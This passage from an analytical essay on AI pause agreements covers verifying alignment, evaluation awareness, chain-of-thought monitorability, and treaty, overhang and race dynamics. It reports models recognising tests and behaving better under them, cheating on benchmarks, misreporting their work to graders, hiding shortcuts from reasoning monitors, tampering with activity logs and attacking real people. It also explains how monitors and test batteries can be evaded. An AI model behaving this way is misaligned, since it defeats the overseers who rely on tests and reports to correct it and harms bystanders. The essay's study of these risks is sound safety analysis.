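| Applying results from weak models to much stronger ones | No safe test in advance | Whether the stronger model behaves in the same way |
| Combining the evidence into an estimate of risk | No direct check | Whether the studies share a hidden mistake |

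AI systems can greatly speed up the tasks in the upper rows without anyone having to trust the systems. A decision to hand over would depend on the judgements in the lower rows, including whether a finished system is aligned.

Bowkis and colleagues examine two ways of getting AI systems to do this harder work reliably. Developers could train them on similar tasks that have known answers, such as predicting the results of past honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over. To check whether it had, they would need either a good theory of when skills carry over or a way to judge the harder work. Alternatively, developers could break a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue over a claim until a human has to judge only one crucial step. But some of the smaller questions would still require difficult judgement, and existing methods cannot satisfactorily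 combine answers that share the same uncertainty.

Researchers can test these methods now on questions with known answers. They could give people without specialist training a problem that an expert can judge, and see whether AI assistance brings them closer to the expert's answer. They could also give a model the records of a research project that finished after the model's training cutoff, and compare its conclusions with the human team's. A pause would leave more time for such tests before anyone relied on the methods.

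In the best case that Alexander describes, researchers would replace today's AI systems with a more mathematical kind and prove that it is aligned, or at least that it lets people correct it. A proof checker could then confirm the central result, whoever produced it. But people would still have to define "aligned" precisely and decide whether the definition captures what they want. With a superintelligence, a small error in that definition could matter a great deal.

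## How anyone would know that alignment had been solved

Suppose that after several years of a pause, researchers report a way to align a superintelligence. Governments then have to decide whether to believe them. Some sceptics doubt that anyone could ever check such a report, and they call alignment unverifiable. They may mean any of three things:

- No general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether that program is aligned.
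- Tests cannot reproduce the conditions that matter, because nobody can safely give an AI system a real chance to take over and see what it does.
- The people who evaluate the evidence cannot judge it reliably.

A pause could produce better tests and evaluators, but not a general procedure for checking whether an AI is aligned, because mathematicians have proved that no such procedure can exist.

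### What undecidability rules out

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone wrote such a predictor. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever. The predictor would therefore be wrong about this program.

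In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property that depends on what a program does, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. This is known as Rice's theorem. For example, a checker that could determine whether any given program will ever launch a missile could also determine whether any harmless program P stops. It would only need to check a new program that runs P and then launches a missile, because that program launches the missile only if P stops. Turing showed that no checker can determine whether P stops for every P, so the missile checker cannot exist. The same reasoning applies to "harms people" or "does what its developers intend", if someone defines these as facts about a program's behaviour.

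Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, draws on such limits in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) to argue that checking an advanced AI system can raise people's confidence in it but never make them certain. One reason is that anything used to check the system would also need to be checked, and so on indefinitely.

The usual reply is that developers need an answer only about one program of their choosing, not a procedure that works for every program. They can use a checker that outputs either "safe" or "don't know", and build only what it labels safe. Such a checker will reject some safe programs, but Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out.

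Developers can also design a system so that a chosen property is easy to prove. Suppose an AI system proposes bank transfers, and a short separate program refuses any transfer that would take the day's total above £1,000. It is then easy to prove that the total stays within the limit, however strange the AI system is, as long as it has no other way to move money. Larger proofs are possible too. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the core of an operating system called seL4 behaves as its specification requires. A proof checker can also be short enough for many people to inspect, which makes the regress of checking each checker less serious.

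"Pursues what its developers intend" is much harder to write down than a spending limit. Developers also don't design today's models line by line. Training sets their enormous numbers of parameters, and nobody knows how to state the property for such a network, let alone prove it. Proving alignment would probably require a different kind of AI, like the more mathematical systems that Alexander hopes for. Rice's theorem doesn't show that this project would fail, but building such a system might take decades, which is a reason to want a long agreement.

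### The first attempt that counts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that researchers can safely test an alignment method only on systems too weak to take over. The method then has to work the first time on a system that could take over, under conditions that no earlier test has reproduced, because nobody gets to try again if it fails. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs.

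Besides being more capable, the stronger system has an option that the weaker one lacked. For example, a misaligned system might try to escape human control only if it had at least a 50% chance of success. If its chance never exceeds 1% while it is weak, it will behave well, and researchers could run 1,000 tests without seeing a problem. If the system instead misbehaved at random in 1% of tests, the probability of such a clean record would be about 0.004%. But a system that is waiting for a real opportunity would pass every test, so a million more tests would not reveal its misalignment.

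Critics of this argument reply that developers would reach superintelligence through a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last. Developers therefore get many smaller first attempts, and they can correct what goes wrong in each before the next. This year's incidents give the reply some support, because people noticed when models attacked real computer systems, and researchers could investigate why. After a July incident in its own testing, the AI Security Institute reran the situation in simulation many times to study the model's behaviour.

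The reply needs several things to be true:

- Dangerous failures appear in a milder form before they can do irreversible harm.
- Developers notice them and fix the cause as well as the symptom.
- Each generation resembles the previous one closely enough for the fix to carry over.
- Developers have enough time between generations to do this work.

An agreement can provide the time, and it can keep successive generations of AI similar by raising the limit on capability in small steps. It has much less influence on whether failures appear early. Small steps give a misaligned system more opportunities to misjudge its chances of success, act too soon and get caught. But a system that judges its chances well would pass every smaller trial and misbehave only when it was likely to succeed.

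### What a passing result is worth

An imperfect test of an alignment method can still be informative. How much a pass should change anyone's mind depends mainly on how often methods that don't work also pass.

Suppose researchers think a new method has a 30% chance of working. They have a test that passes 95% of working methods and 40% of failing ones. Out of 1,000 methods like this, 300 work, and 285 of those pass. The other 700 fail, and 280 of those pass too. The chance that a method works, given that it passed, is

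285 / (285 + 280) ≈ 50%.

Passing the test raises confidence in a method from 30% to about 50%, which is too low to justify building a superintelligence. The next table changes only the share of ineffective methods that pass.

| Failing methods that pass | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|
| 95% | 30% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 1% | 98% |
| 0.4% | 99% |

In the top row, failing methods pass as often as working ones, so the test provides no information. This is the case for the system that waits for its opportunity. Almost all of a test's value comes from catching methods that don't work. Even if all the working methods passed instead of 95%, confidence would rise only from 50% to 52%.

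Researchers can also combine tests. Two independent tests of the original quality would raise confidence to 71%, and seven would raise it above 99%, but tests are not independent if a model can recognise all of them.

A longer pause gives researchers time to try more methods, and each is another opportunity for a false pass. Suppose none of the methods that researchers try during a pause works, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing. After ten methods, the chance that at least one has passed is

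1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

If each method that doesn't work has an independent 10% chance of passing the tests, the chance that at least one of twenty passes is 88%. If the parties have agreed to resume development once a method passes, they will probably resume with one that doesn't work, even if every researcher was honest and careful. More years can therefore produce more false passes unless the tests also improve. If researchers try one method a year and halve the 10% chance each year, the chance of at least one false pass is about 19% after ten years and hardly rises after that.

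Testing more methods doesn't make each pass less trustworthy, as long as the new methods are as promising as the old ones, and some of the new ones may work. Suppose that one method in twenty works, and that a test passes 95% of the methods that work and 10% of those that don't. About two times out of three, the first method to pass will be one that doesn't work. Extra years make researchers more likely to find a method that passes, but only a better test makes that method more likely to work.

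### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, can make failing alignment methods look like working ones. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation. The results of those runs are not necessarily wrong, because a model can suspect a test and still behave exactly as it would otherwise. Researchers call this evaluation invariance, and if they could establish it, the suspicion would not matter much.

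Anthropic has looked for signs that awareness of being tested affects what its models do, using a method described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator reviews each audit transcript with tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge scores how far the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means the awareness connects to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the choices changed. A model that becomes slightly more polite when it suspects a test could get the same score as one that hides a plan.

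*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gives some idea of how large the effect can be. Models faced a task with a tempting way to cheat, and some prompts began with an extra sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards.

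| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A developer who ran only the announced version would conclude that cheating had fallen by 46 percentage points between the two models. Without the announcement it fell by 23 points, so half of the apparent improvement depends on telling the model that its behaviour is being measured. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The result comes from one environment, and the announcement may also have revealed what the testers wanted to see.

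Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In the AI Security Institute's July incident, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task, through the software they used. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

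Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model thought nobody real was involved. Good behaviour is less reliable evidence of alignment when a model suspects a test, since the suspicion may be why it behaves well. This makes it harder to show that a model is aligned than to show that it isn't.

Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. It added that the model voices suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The rating may well be right for this model, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with it. But Mowshowitz describes marginal judgements about Anthropic's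 risk categories as "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether the model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but with a superintelligence, one bad decision could be enough for a catastrophe.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Developers can also watch a model while it works. Most frontier models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a second AI system can read it for signs of trouble. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the general property, monitorability, as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Monitoring could help with test awareness, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being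 tested might write that in its chain of thought.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the model needs that reasoning to do anything both difficult and dangerous, and if what it writes reflects what it is doing. Both are less true than they used to be. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the same tests could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, and the institute has no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use without being told to.

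The institute's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews and warned that the foundations of oversight would probably erode without intervention. By December the institute had results from its own tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

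OpenAI researchers expect the trend to continue. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports on what makes models better able to work without written reasoning and to control what they write. Models that predict text better can do more without writing, and some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results, can increase a model's control over its written reasoning, as can training on text from other models. Neither ability is a perfect measure of monitorability, but together they indicate that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

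A drawback of pausing late is that people would understand less about how the stronger models work. An earlier pause would leave researchers with models whose reasoning is easier to follow, and give them time to find other ways of monitoring before having to rely on them.

Developers can damage the evidence by training on it. Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

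If the 26% increase applies to shortcuts as a whole, a model that takes 100 shortcuts at the start of training takes 126 at the end. It mentions 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, so the number it doesn't mention roughly quadruples, from 11 to 46. Someone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would think the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

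A ban on such training would be a sensible term for an agreement, though inspectors would need access to each company's training methods to enforce it. The ban would not stop models from learning to behave differently when monitored. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

The AI Security Institute still considers monitoring valuable, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with records of their own activity, but their reasoning remained readable in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any had successfully altered it. But the institute sees no sign that the downward trends will reverse by themselves.

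### Evidence that people misjudge

Even when a test produces the right evidence, someone has to interpret it. While checking Fable 5.2's results on a cheating benchmark, peralice saw that the automatic graders had marked some runs as cheating. The model's account of its work made the graders seem wrong, but closer inspection showed they were right. Fable 5.2 had described its solutions with slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference changed what the solutions did. A hurried reviewer might have believed the model's account and wrongly cleared those runs.

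Other evidence is ambiguous even after careful examination. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* acknowledges that behavioural tests don't clearly distinguish mistakes from intentional patterns. Researchers who use tools to read a model's internal activity also lose information when they translate what they find into a concept such as "goal". The essay proposes that developers react to a warning sign if it leads well-informed experts to believe that a model is less aligned than they expected, or that it has a non-negligible chance of being severely misaligned. This relies on the experts' judgement, and they may share a mistaken theory. AI systems could help them read more of the evidence, but a misaligned system might deliberately underperform at that work.

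Researchers can measure how good evaluators are by giving them cases with known answers. For example, one team can train a model to have a hidden aim, and another can try to find it. Anthropic reports that in its first major trial of this kind, under relatively favourable conditions, several independent methods revealed facts about a model's alignment that ordinary behavioural tests did not. Developers in a race have little time to repeat such trials with better-hidden aims. Competition also affects how they treat ambiguous results. Anthropic considers it prudent for a developer to investigate more risks, and more deeply, when it has reasonable assurance that others aren't already taking much greater risks. An agreement that developers kept to would provide that assurance.

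### What a safety case would have to show

A regulator who will not accept a developer's word could ask for a safety case, in which the developer might argue that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. Developers can combine all three arguments for today's models. Pachocki describes monitorability, which is part of the second argument, as a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases. Google's chapter on loss of control includes threat models, an alignment assessment and the key assumptions behind its conclusions. A safety case for a superintelligence would have to rely almost entirely on alignment, because the system would by definition be very capable and nobody could count on safeguards to hold.

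*Putting up Bumpers* shows what an argument from alignment might look like for early AGI, Anthropic's term for systems as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. Developers would train a model and examine it at several points with many different methods. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. Once the warning signs stopped, they would release the model gradually and keep monitoring it. If the attempts kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and explain publicly why alignment looks intractable.

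The proposal depends on two hypotheses. The first is that the process is fairly likely to produce a model that shows no warning signs after a reasonably small number of attempts. The second is that such a model is very likely to be aligned. A safety case would have to establish the second hypothesis, which requires several separate claims.

| Claim | Evidence that bumpers could provide | What could still be wrong |
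|---|---|---|
| The model behaves well in tests | Audits with many methods | Nobody may have thought of the failure that matters |
| It behaves the same way outside them | Readings of its internal activity, and monitoring after release | Ordinary use may never offer it a real chance to take over |
| The tests would catch a misaligned model | Trials on models that researchers have deliberately misaligned | Naturally misaligned models may be different |
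| Retraining removed the cause | Tracing the problem to particular training data or rewards | The model may have learned to avoid the tests |
| The result holds for a stronger model | A new round of audits for each generation | The methods may stop working as capability rises |

The claim about retraining is vulnerable to a worse form of the problem with the ten failing methods. Developers change the model because a test caught it, rather than drawing a new version at random, so every round selects somewhat for versions that the test cannot catch. Anthropic thinks developers with excellent versions of all its proposed bumpers might plausibly run the process thousands of times without weakening them much. With only two or three bumpers, an unlucky developer could fail after a few rounds.

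Adding bumpers greatly reduces the risk of missing a misaligned model if the bumpers fail independently. Suppose every round produces a misaligned model, and each bumper independently misses one such model in ten. With two bumpers, one model in a hundred gets past both, so the chance that at least one gets through in ten rounds is about 10%. With six bumpers, one in a million gets through, and the risk over a thousand rounds is just 0.1%. But if one misaligned model in a hundred can recognise every test and behave well during it, adding bumpers hardly helps. The chance of a miss stays at about 1% per round, which adds up to 63% over 100 rounds. Anthropic expects that no early AGI system could evade half a dozen good bumpers at once, partly because it would have to hide its intentions in both its internal activity and its written reasoning. The trends in monitorability make this argument weaker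 than it was in 2025.

Developers could protect some of the evidence by reserving one or two tests for the final decision and never adjusting a model in response to them. If the model failed, they could not retrain it and reuse the same test, because the test would no longer be independent. A regulator would therefore need a supply of new tests, perhaps from people who don't work for the developer.

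Showing that the tests are good enough would also take a great deal of evidence. In the earlier example, reaching 99% confidence in a method with a 30% prior chance of working required that methods that don't work pass only about 0.4% of the time. To be 95% sure that the rate is that low, researchers would have to test about 730 independently made misaligned models and catch every one. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of misaligned models that people know how to make. Anthropic makes a similar point about its proposed exercises, in which experts who know all the bumpers try to build a model that gets past them. If the experts succeed, the bumpers need work, but their failure is only indirect evidence of safety because the range of possible misaligned models is so large.

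Anthropic expects early AGI to differ from current models only in degree, so similar methods should work on both. For systems that reason far better than people, it expects both parts of the proposal's hypothesis to start failing. The process might never eliminate the warning signs, and even if it did, the system might have found ways around the tests that no human would have imagined. The plan at that stage is to have early AGI systems do much of the safety research.

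Anthropic accepts that its bumpers approach largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety. It chose the approach because a thorough science of alignment could easily take many years, and developers in a competitive, lightly regulated industry could not count on having that long. If an agreement were in force, that reason would be much weaker. Researchers could run trials on hundreds of deliberately misaligned models, develop tests that models cannot recognise as tests, and try to build systems with provable properties. Each would take years to do well, so the standard of proof that governments can reasonably demand depends on how long they can keep the restraint in place.

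## How long an agreement could last and what happens when it ends

An agreement has to last at least as long as the research it protects. Amodei hopes for a year or two, Plan A sets aside five years for AI researchers, and Kokotajlo thinks people working without AI would probably need more than a decade. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps a good deal longer, but doubts it could do so for decades. An agreement might therefore last long enough for AI systems to do the research, but probably not long enough for people to do it without them.

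Even a fairly stable agreement may not last long enough for developers to solve alignment. If it has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 77% chance of lasting five years, 60% of lasting ten and 36% of lasting twenty. At 10% a year, those figures fall to 59%, 35% and 12%. The yearly chance of collapse may also rise as the agreement ages.

### Why Plan A's supporters want to finish within a decade or two

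In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander treats the collapse of the deal as the biggest risk of going too slowly. START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, together lasted a few decades. Russia and the United States stopped cooperating under New START in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A treaty can also fail while still in force. Carlsmith points out that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite agreeing to a ban, because the ban had no effective means of verification.

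Hidden chips are another reason to hurry. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. If a country hid the other 1.5% and used them to build the most dangerous AI it could, the project calculates that the country would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

Carlsmith's figures suggest that secret projects could become dangerous sooner. They use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a project with 1.5% of the leader's chips would need about six halvings, or four years, to match a frontier that had stopped advancing. The estimate's range of 5 to 14 months per halving means this could take from two and a half to seven years. A secret project with few chips would probably improve its algorithms more slowly than the whole industry has, and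 Plan A also restricts work on algorithms. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan doubts that regulators could slow this work by more than half, because they would struggle to notice small improvements and governments would rarely risk a diplomatic crisis over any one of them. Slowing the work by half would extend the four years to eight.

AI progress that the agreement still allows also makes secret projects easier. Alexander expects that systems that now need a city-sized data centre might one day need only the hardware of a university department. No country could then be sure that its rival wasn't hiding such a system. Preventing this might require authoritarian measures or slower economic growth. Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, also continue during a delay. Alexander thinks they would eventually outweigh the benefit of more alignment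 research, though only after decades.

### The agreement clock

An agreement can weaken even while everyone obeys it. In Gan's two-country model, the follower starts six months behind the leader. If the follower secretly resumed research on the first day of a pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader's work, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes.

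If both countries keep to the agreement, the gap in capability stays the same, but Gan assumes that their computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that starts cheating after one year has four times as much computing power as it had at the start and catches up in 8.61 months. If it starts after two years, it has sixteen times as much and catches up in 5.74 months. The longer the agreement lasts, the less time the leader has to notice cheating and respond.

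To deter cheating in a shorter time, the countries have to pay for more monitoring. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both hold back, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, and 1 if both race. Let m be the monthly rate at which inspectors would uncover a cheat, and w the number of months they have. The chance of missing a cheat is then e^(−mw), and cheating stops paying when

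3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5,

which requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. But monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. This limits m to 1.5/27, or about 0.056. To reach 0.383 at that rate, inspectors need 6.89 months, and the follower's catch-up time drops below this at month 18.9. After that, the two countries could still deter each other, but they would rather race than pay for it.

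This standard for monitoring is low, because with just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times the most either country would accept, even at the start.

The date depends heavily on the inputs:

| Version of the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
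|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| The follower does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months after an alarm | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Two equal countries, with a 12-month lead decisive | 12.4 |

Matched safety research makes cooperation safer, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more valuable. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement in the example would not break down at month 31.8. From that point on, a cheater would not have time to overtake the others before the pause ended at month 36.

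Gan assumes these inputs and does not offer the dates as forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The example also assumes that a leader overtaken during the pause has decisively lost. In the same model, a leader that waited out all 36 months while the follower cheated would still complete its takeoff first, at month 39.6, so the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating if only finishing first mattered.

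Cooperation also depends on how dangerous governments think a race would be, and a very high estimate can undermine it at first. The main example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. If governments instead accept the 80% from Gan's full-speed scenario, the leader would at first rather stay paused than respond to cheating by racing, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, and cooperation then holds until month 10.4. If governments think a race carries only a 28% risk, cooperation is worth so little to them that it fails almost immediately.

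### Setting the clock beside Plan A

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, about three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. The plan would also make America and China more alike, which would shorten the time cooperation lasts. According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research organisation Forethought, America would go from having ten times China's computing power to having less than twice as much by 2040.

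But computing power would grow more slowly than Gan assumes. Forethought quotes figures from the AI Futures Project that imply growth of roughly 1.6 times a year in the later 2030s, compared with four times a year in Gan's example. Gan has a formula for two equal countries, which gives the last month of cooperation as

(1/γ) × ln[(e^(12γ) − 1) / (e^(6.89γ) − 1)],

where γ is half the monthly growth rate of computing power. Gan's growth rate gives the 12.4 months in the table. Plan A's gives about 31.5 months, still only half of what the plan needs. If monitoring also cost half as much, the figure would be about 69 months, and the agreement could last the full five years. Since these results keep Gan's invented payoffs, they mainly show how much depends on cheap monitoring and slow growth in computing power.

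Current growth is in between. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the growth of OpenAI's computing power at about 2.2 times a year, and estimates that each further tenfold increase will add about a year to the time needed to build it. If whole countries' computing power grew at that rate, the formula would give about 20 months. If it didn't grow at all, the formula would give no time limit.

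### How an overhang can cancel the time gained

Growing computing power also adds to the overhang when an agreement ends. Developers can then combine the extra computing power with algorithms they were not allowed to use, and progress much faster than they could have before the pause.

A short pause can lose as much time as it gains. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof is most concerned with the time developers spend in a "critical window", when models are advanced enough to make preparation very productive but not yet very dangerous. Suppose developers would normally take 12 months to cross this window, but they pause for six months just before it and the overhang then makes progress 1.5 times as fast. They cross the window in eight months, so researchers gain six months before the window and lose four months inside it. If a month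 in the window is worth more than 1.5 months before it, the pause has done harm. If the overhang instead makes progress twice as fast, the window takes only six months and the pause gains no time.

The effect is weaker if the window is further away, because developers have time to use up the overhang before they reach it. A longer pause that still ends before the window doesn't solve the problem, because the overhang keeps growing. felipecalerof proposes starting the slowdown before the window and continuing it throughout, under a limit that rises gradually.

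Forethought worries about a much larger overhang. In Plan A, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. More companies and countries would also have enough computing power to start one.

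Whether this makes the agreement a bad bet depends on how dangerous AI would have been without it. Let q be the chance that the agreement collapses. It lowers the overall risk only if

q < (risk with no agreement − risk if it holds) / (risk if it collapses − risk if it holds).

Someone pessimistic might put the risk at 75% with no agreement, 10% if an agreement holds and 95% if it collapses. The agreement is then worth having unless its chance of collapse is above 76%. Someone more optimistic might put the same risks at 10%, 2% and 50%, which lowers the maximum acceptable chance of collapse to 17%. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 40% chance of collapsing within ten years, which is low enough for the pessimist to sign but too high for the optimist. Forethought makes the same point without these numbers and is sympathetic to Plan A overall.

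### Ways to limit the overhang

Plan A would deter cheating by threatening to destroy the cheater's data centres. The United States would keep nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would keep its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's if it detected cheating. Forethought doubts that either country would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and race. Destroying the American data centres would be enormously expensive and wouldn't help China win, because the Americans might already have copied their new models elsewhere. To prevent quick rebuilding, the countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

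Forethought would rather freeze computing power at first and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. There would be less computing power to misuse if the agreement failed, and the clock in Gan's model would stop. But better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and it may produce models whose reasoning people can't read. Forethought still prefers to start this way because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable ones. The suggestions for further work on *Plan A* include a version that limits computing power more than algorithms, partly because it would be easier to enforce.

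A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposes going further and dismantling the chip industry, including its factories and the machines that equip them. If the agreement then collapsed, developers would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, and governments could use that time to revive it. One of Plan A's authors replies that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worries about secret projects, because a hidden stock of 100,000 chips that would matter little in a world full of chips might be decisive if almost no others existed. The commenter thinks spies would probably find such a project, and that its chips would wear out after about five years.

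A less drastic option is a gradual restart, in which the parties raise the limit in steps so that developers use up the overhang slowly. This works when governments end a pause on purpose, but not if the agreement collapses, because nobody would then be enforcing the steps. A shortage of chips would slow everyone down in either case.

### How an expiry date brings back the race

A fixed end date can weaken an agreement before it arrives. Suppose each year of mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, a year of cheating on a rival that holds back is worth 4, and a year of open racing is worth 2. Cheating gains 1 this year and then loses 1 in every later year that the agreement would have lasted. If there is always a chance p that it will continue for another year, the expected loss is

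p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p),

so restraint pays as long as p is at least one half. In the last year before a fixed expiry, p is zero and both countries cheat. Since they know this in advance, they have nothing to protect in the year before either, and the same reasoning carries back to the first year. Gan notes that the prospect of repeated renewals could make cooperation easier.

If both governments think racing is dangerous enough, their situation is a stag hunt and they have no reason to cheat even in the final year. They would still have to prepare for the agreement's end, and they could stockpile chips, plan large training runs and move their best researchers from safety to capabilities without breaking the agreement. These preparations help only the country that makes them, while safety findings help everyone if countries share them, so each country has more reason to shift effort from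 safety research to preparation as the end date approaches.

### Deciding whether to go ahead

Suppose the agreement is close to failing, and researchers have an alignment method that they think is 70% likely to be sound. If it isn't, using it to build a superintelligence will kill everyone. Two more years of work would raise the figure to 90%. If the agreement fails before then, a less careful rival will build a superintelligence using a method that is 50% likely to be sound. Assume for now that whoever builds superintelligence first can safely prevent anyone else from doing so.

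Let x be the chance that the agreement survives for two more years. If the careful developer waits, humanity's chance of survival is

0.9x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5 + 0.4x.

If the developer goes ahead now, the probability that humanity survives is 0.7. Waiting gives a higher probability only if the agreement has a better than even chance of holding. When the agreement is more likely than not to fail, even a developer that cares only about human survival does best to accept a 30% chance of killing everyone.

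Most developers and governments would also care who wins. The last column of the table assumes that a future led by their rival is half as good, in their view, as one they lead, and that they would still lead after two more years.

| Chance that the rival's method is sound | Agreement must be at least this likely to survive if only human survival counts | The same, if a rival's success counts half |
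|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 69% |
| 70% | 0% | 64% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% |

A developer that cares only about survival has no reason to hurry once its rival's method is as good as its own. One that also wants to win may go ahead despite a 30% chance of killing everyone, even when its rival's method is certain to work.

The case for going ahead is much weaker if the first superintelligence can't stop a second. If the rival builds its own anyway and the two alignment methods fail independently, both have to work, so the chance of survival is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Waiting gives at least a 0.5 chance, so a developer that cares only about survival should wait, no matter how likely the agreement is to collapse.

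The rival may make the same calculation. If each side thinks its own method is 70% likely to be sound and the other's only 50%, both will go ahead when they expect the agreement to fail, and each will want to move first. The agreement could then end because each side expects the other to leave, even if both would otherwise have kept it for another year. Plan A would need a way to settle such a dispute. A critic of the AI Futures Project objects that the plan describes in detail how governments would monitor computing power but has no decision procedures.

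Carlsmith expects any restraint to involve repeated decisions of this kind, and thinks changing the safety standards may make sense if unapproved projects are catching up. A regulator who insisted on 90% while a rival prepared to launch at 50% could leave the world worse off than one who accepted 70%. But if developers know that pressure will lower the standard, they have a reason to apply it.

Sharing the method would help more than lowering the standard. If the careful developer shares its method and the rival uses it, the rival's chance of success rises from 50% to 70%. Neither side would then have to launch first to protect humanity from the other using a worse method. The careful developer may still want to win, and the 70% method may still be unsound.

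## Halting without an end date if alignment proves too hard

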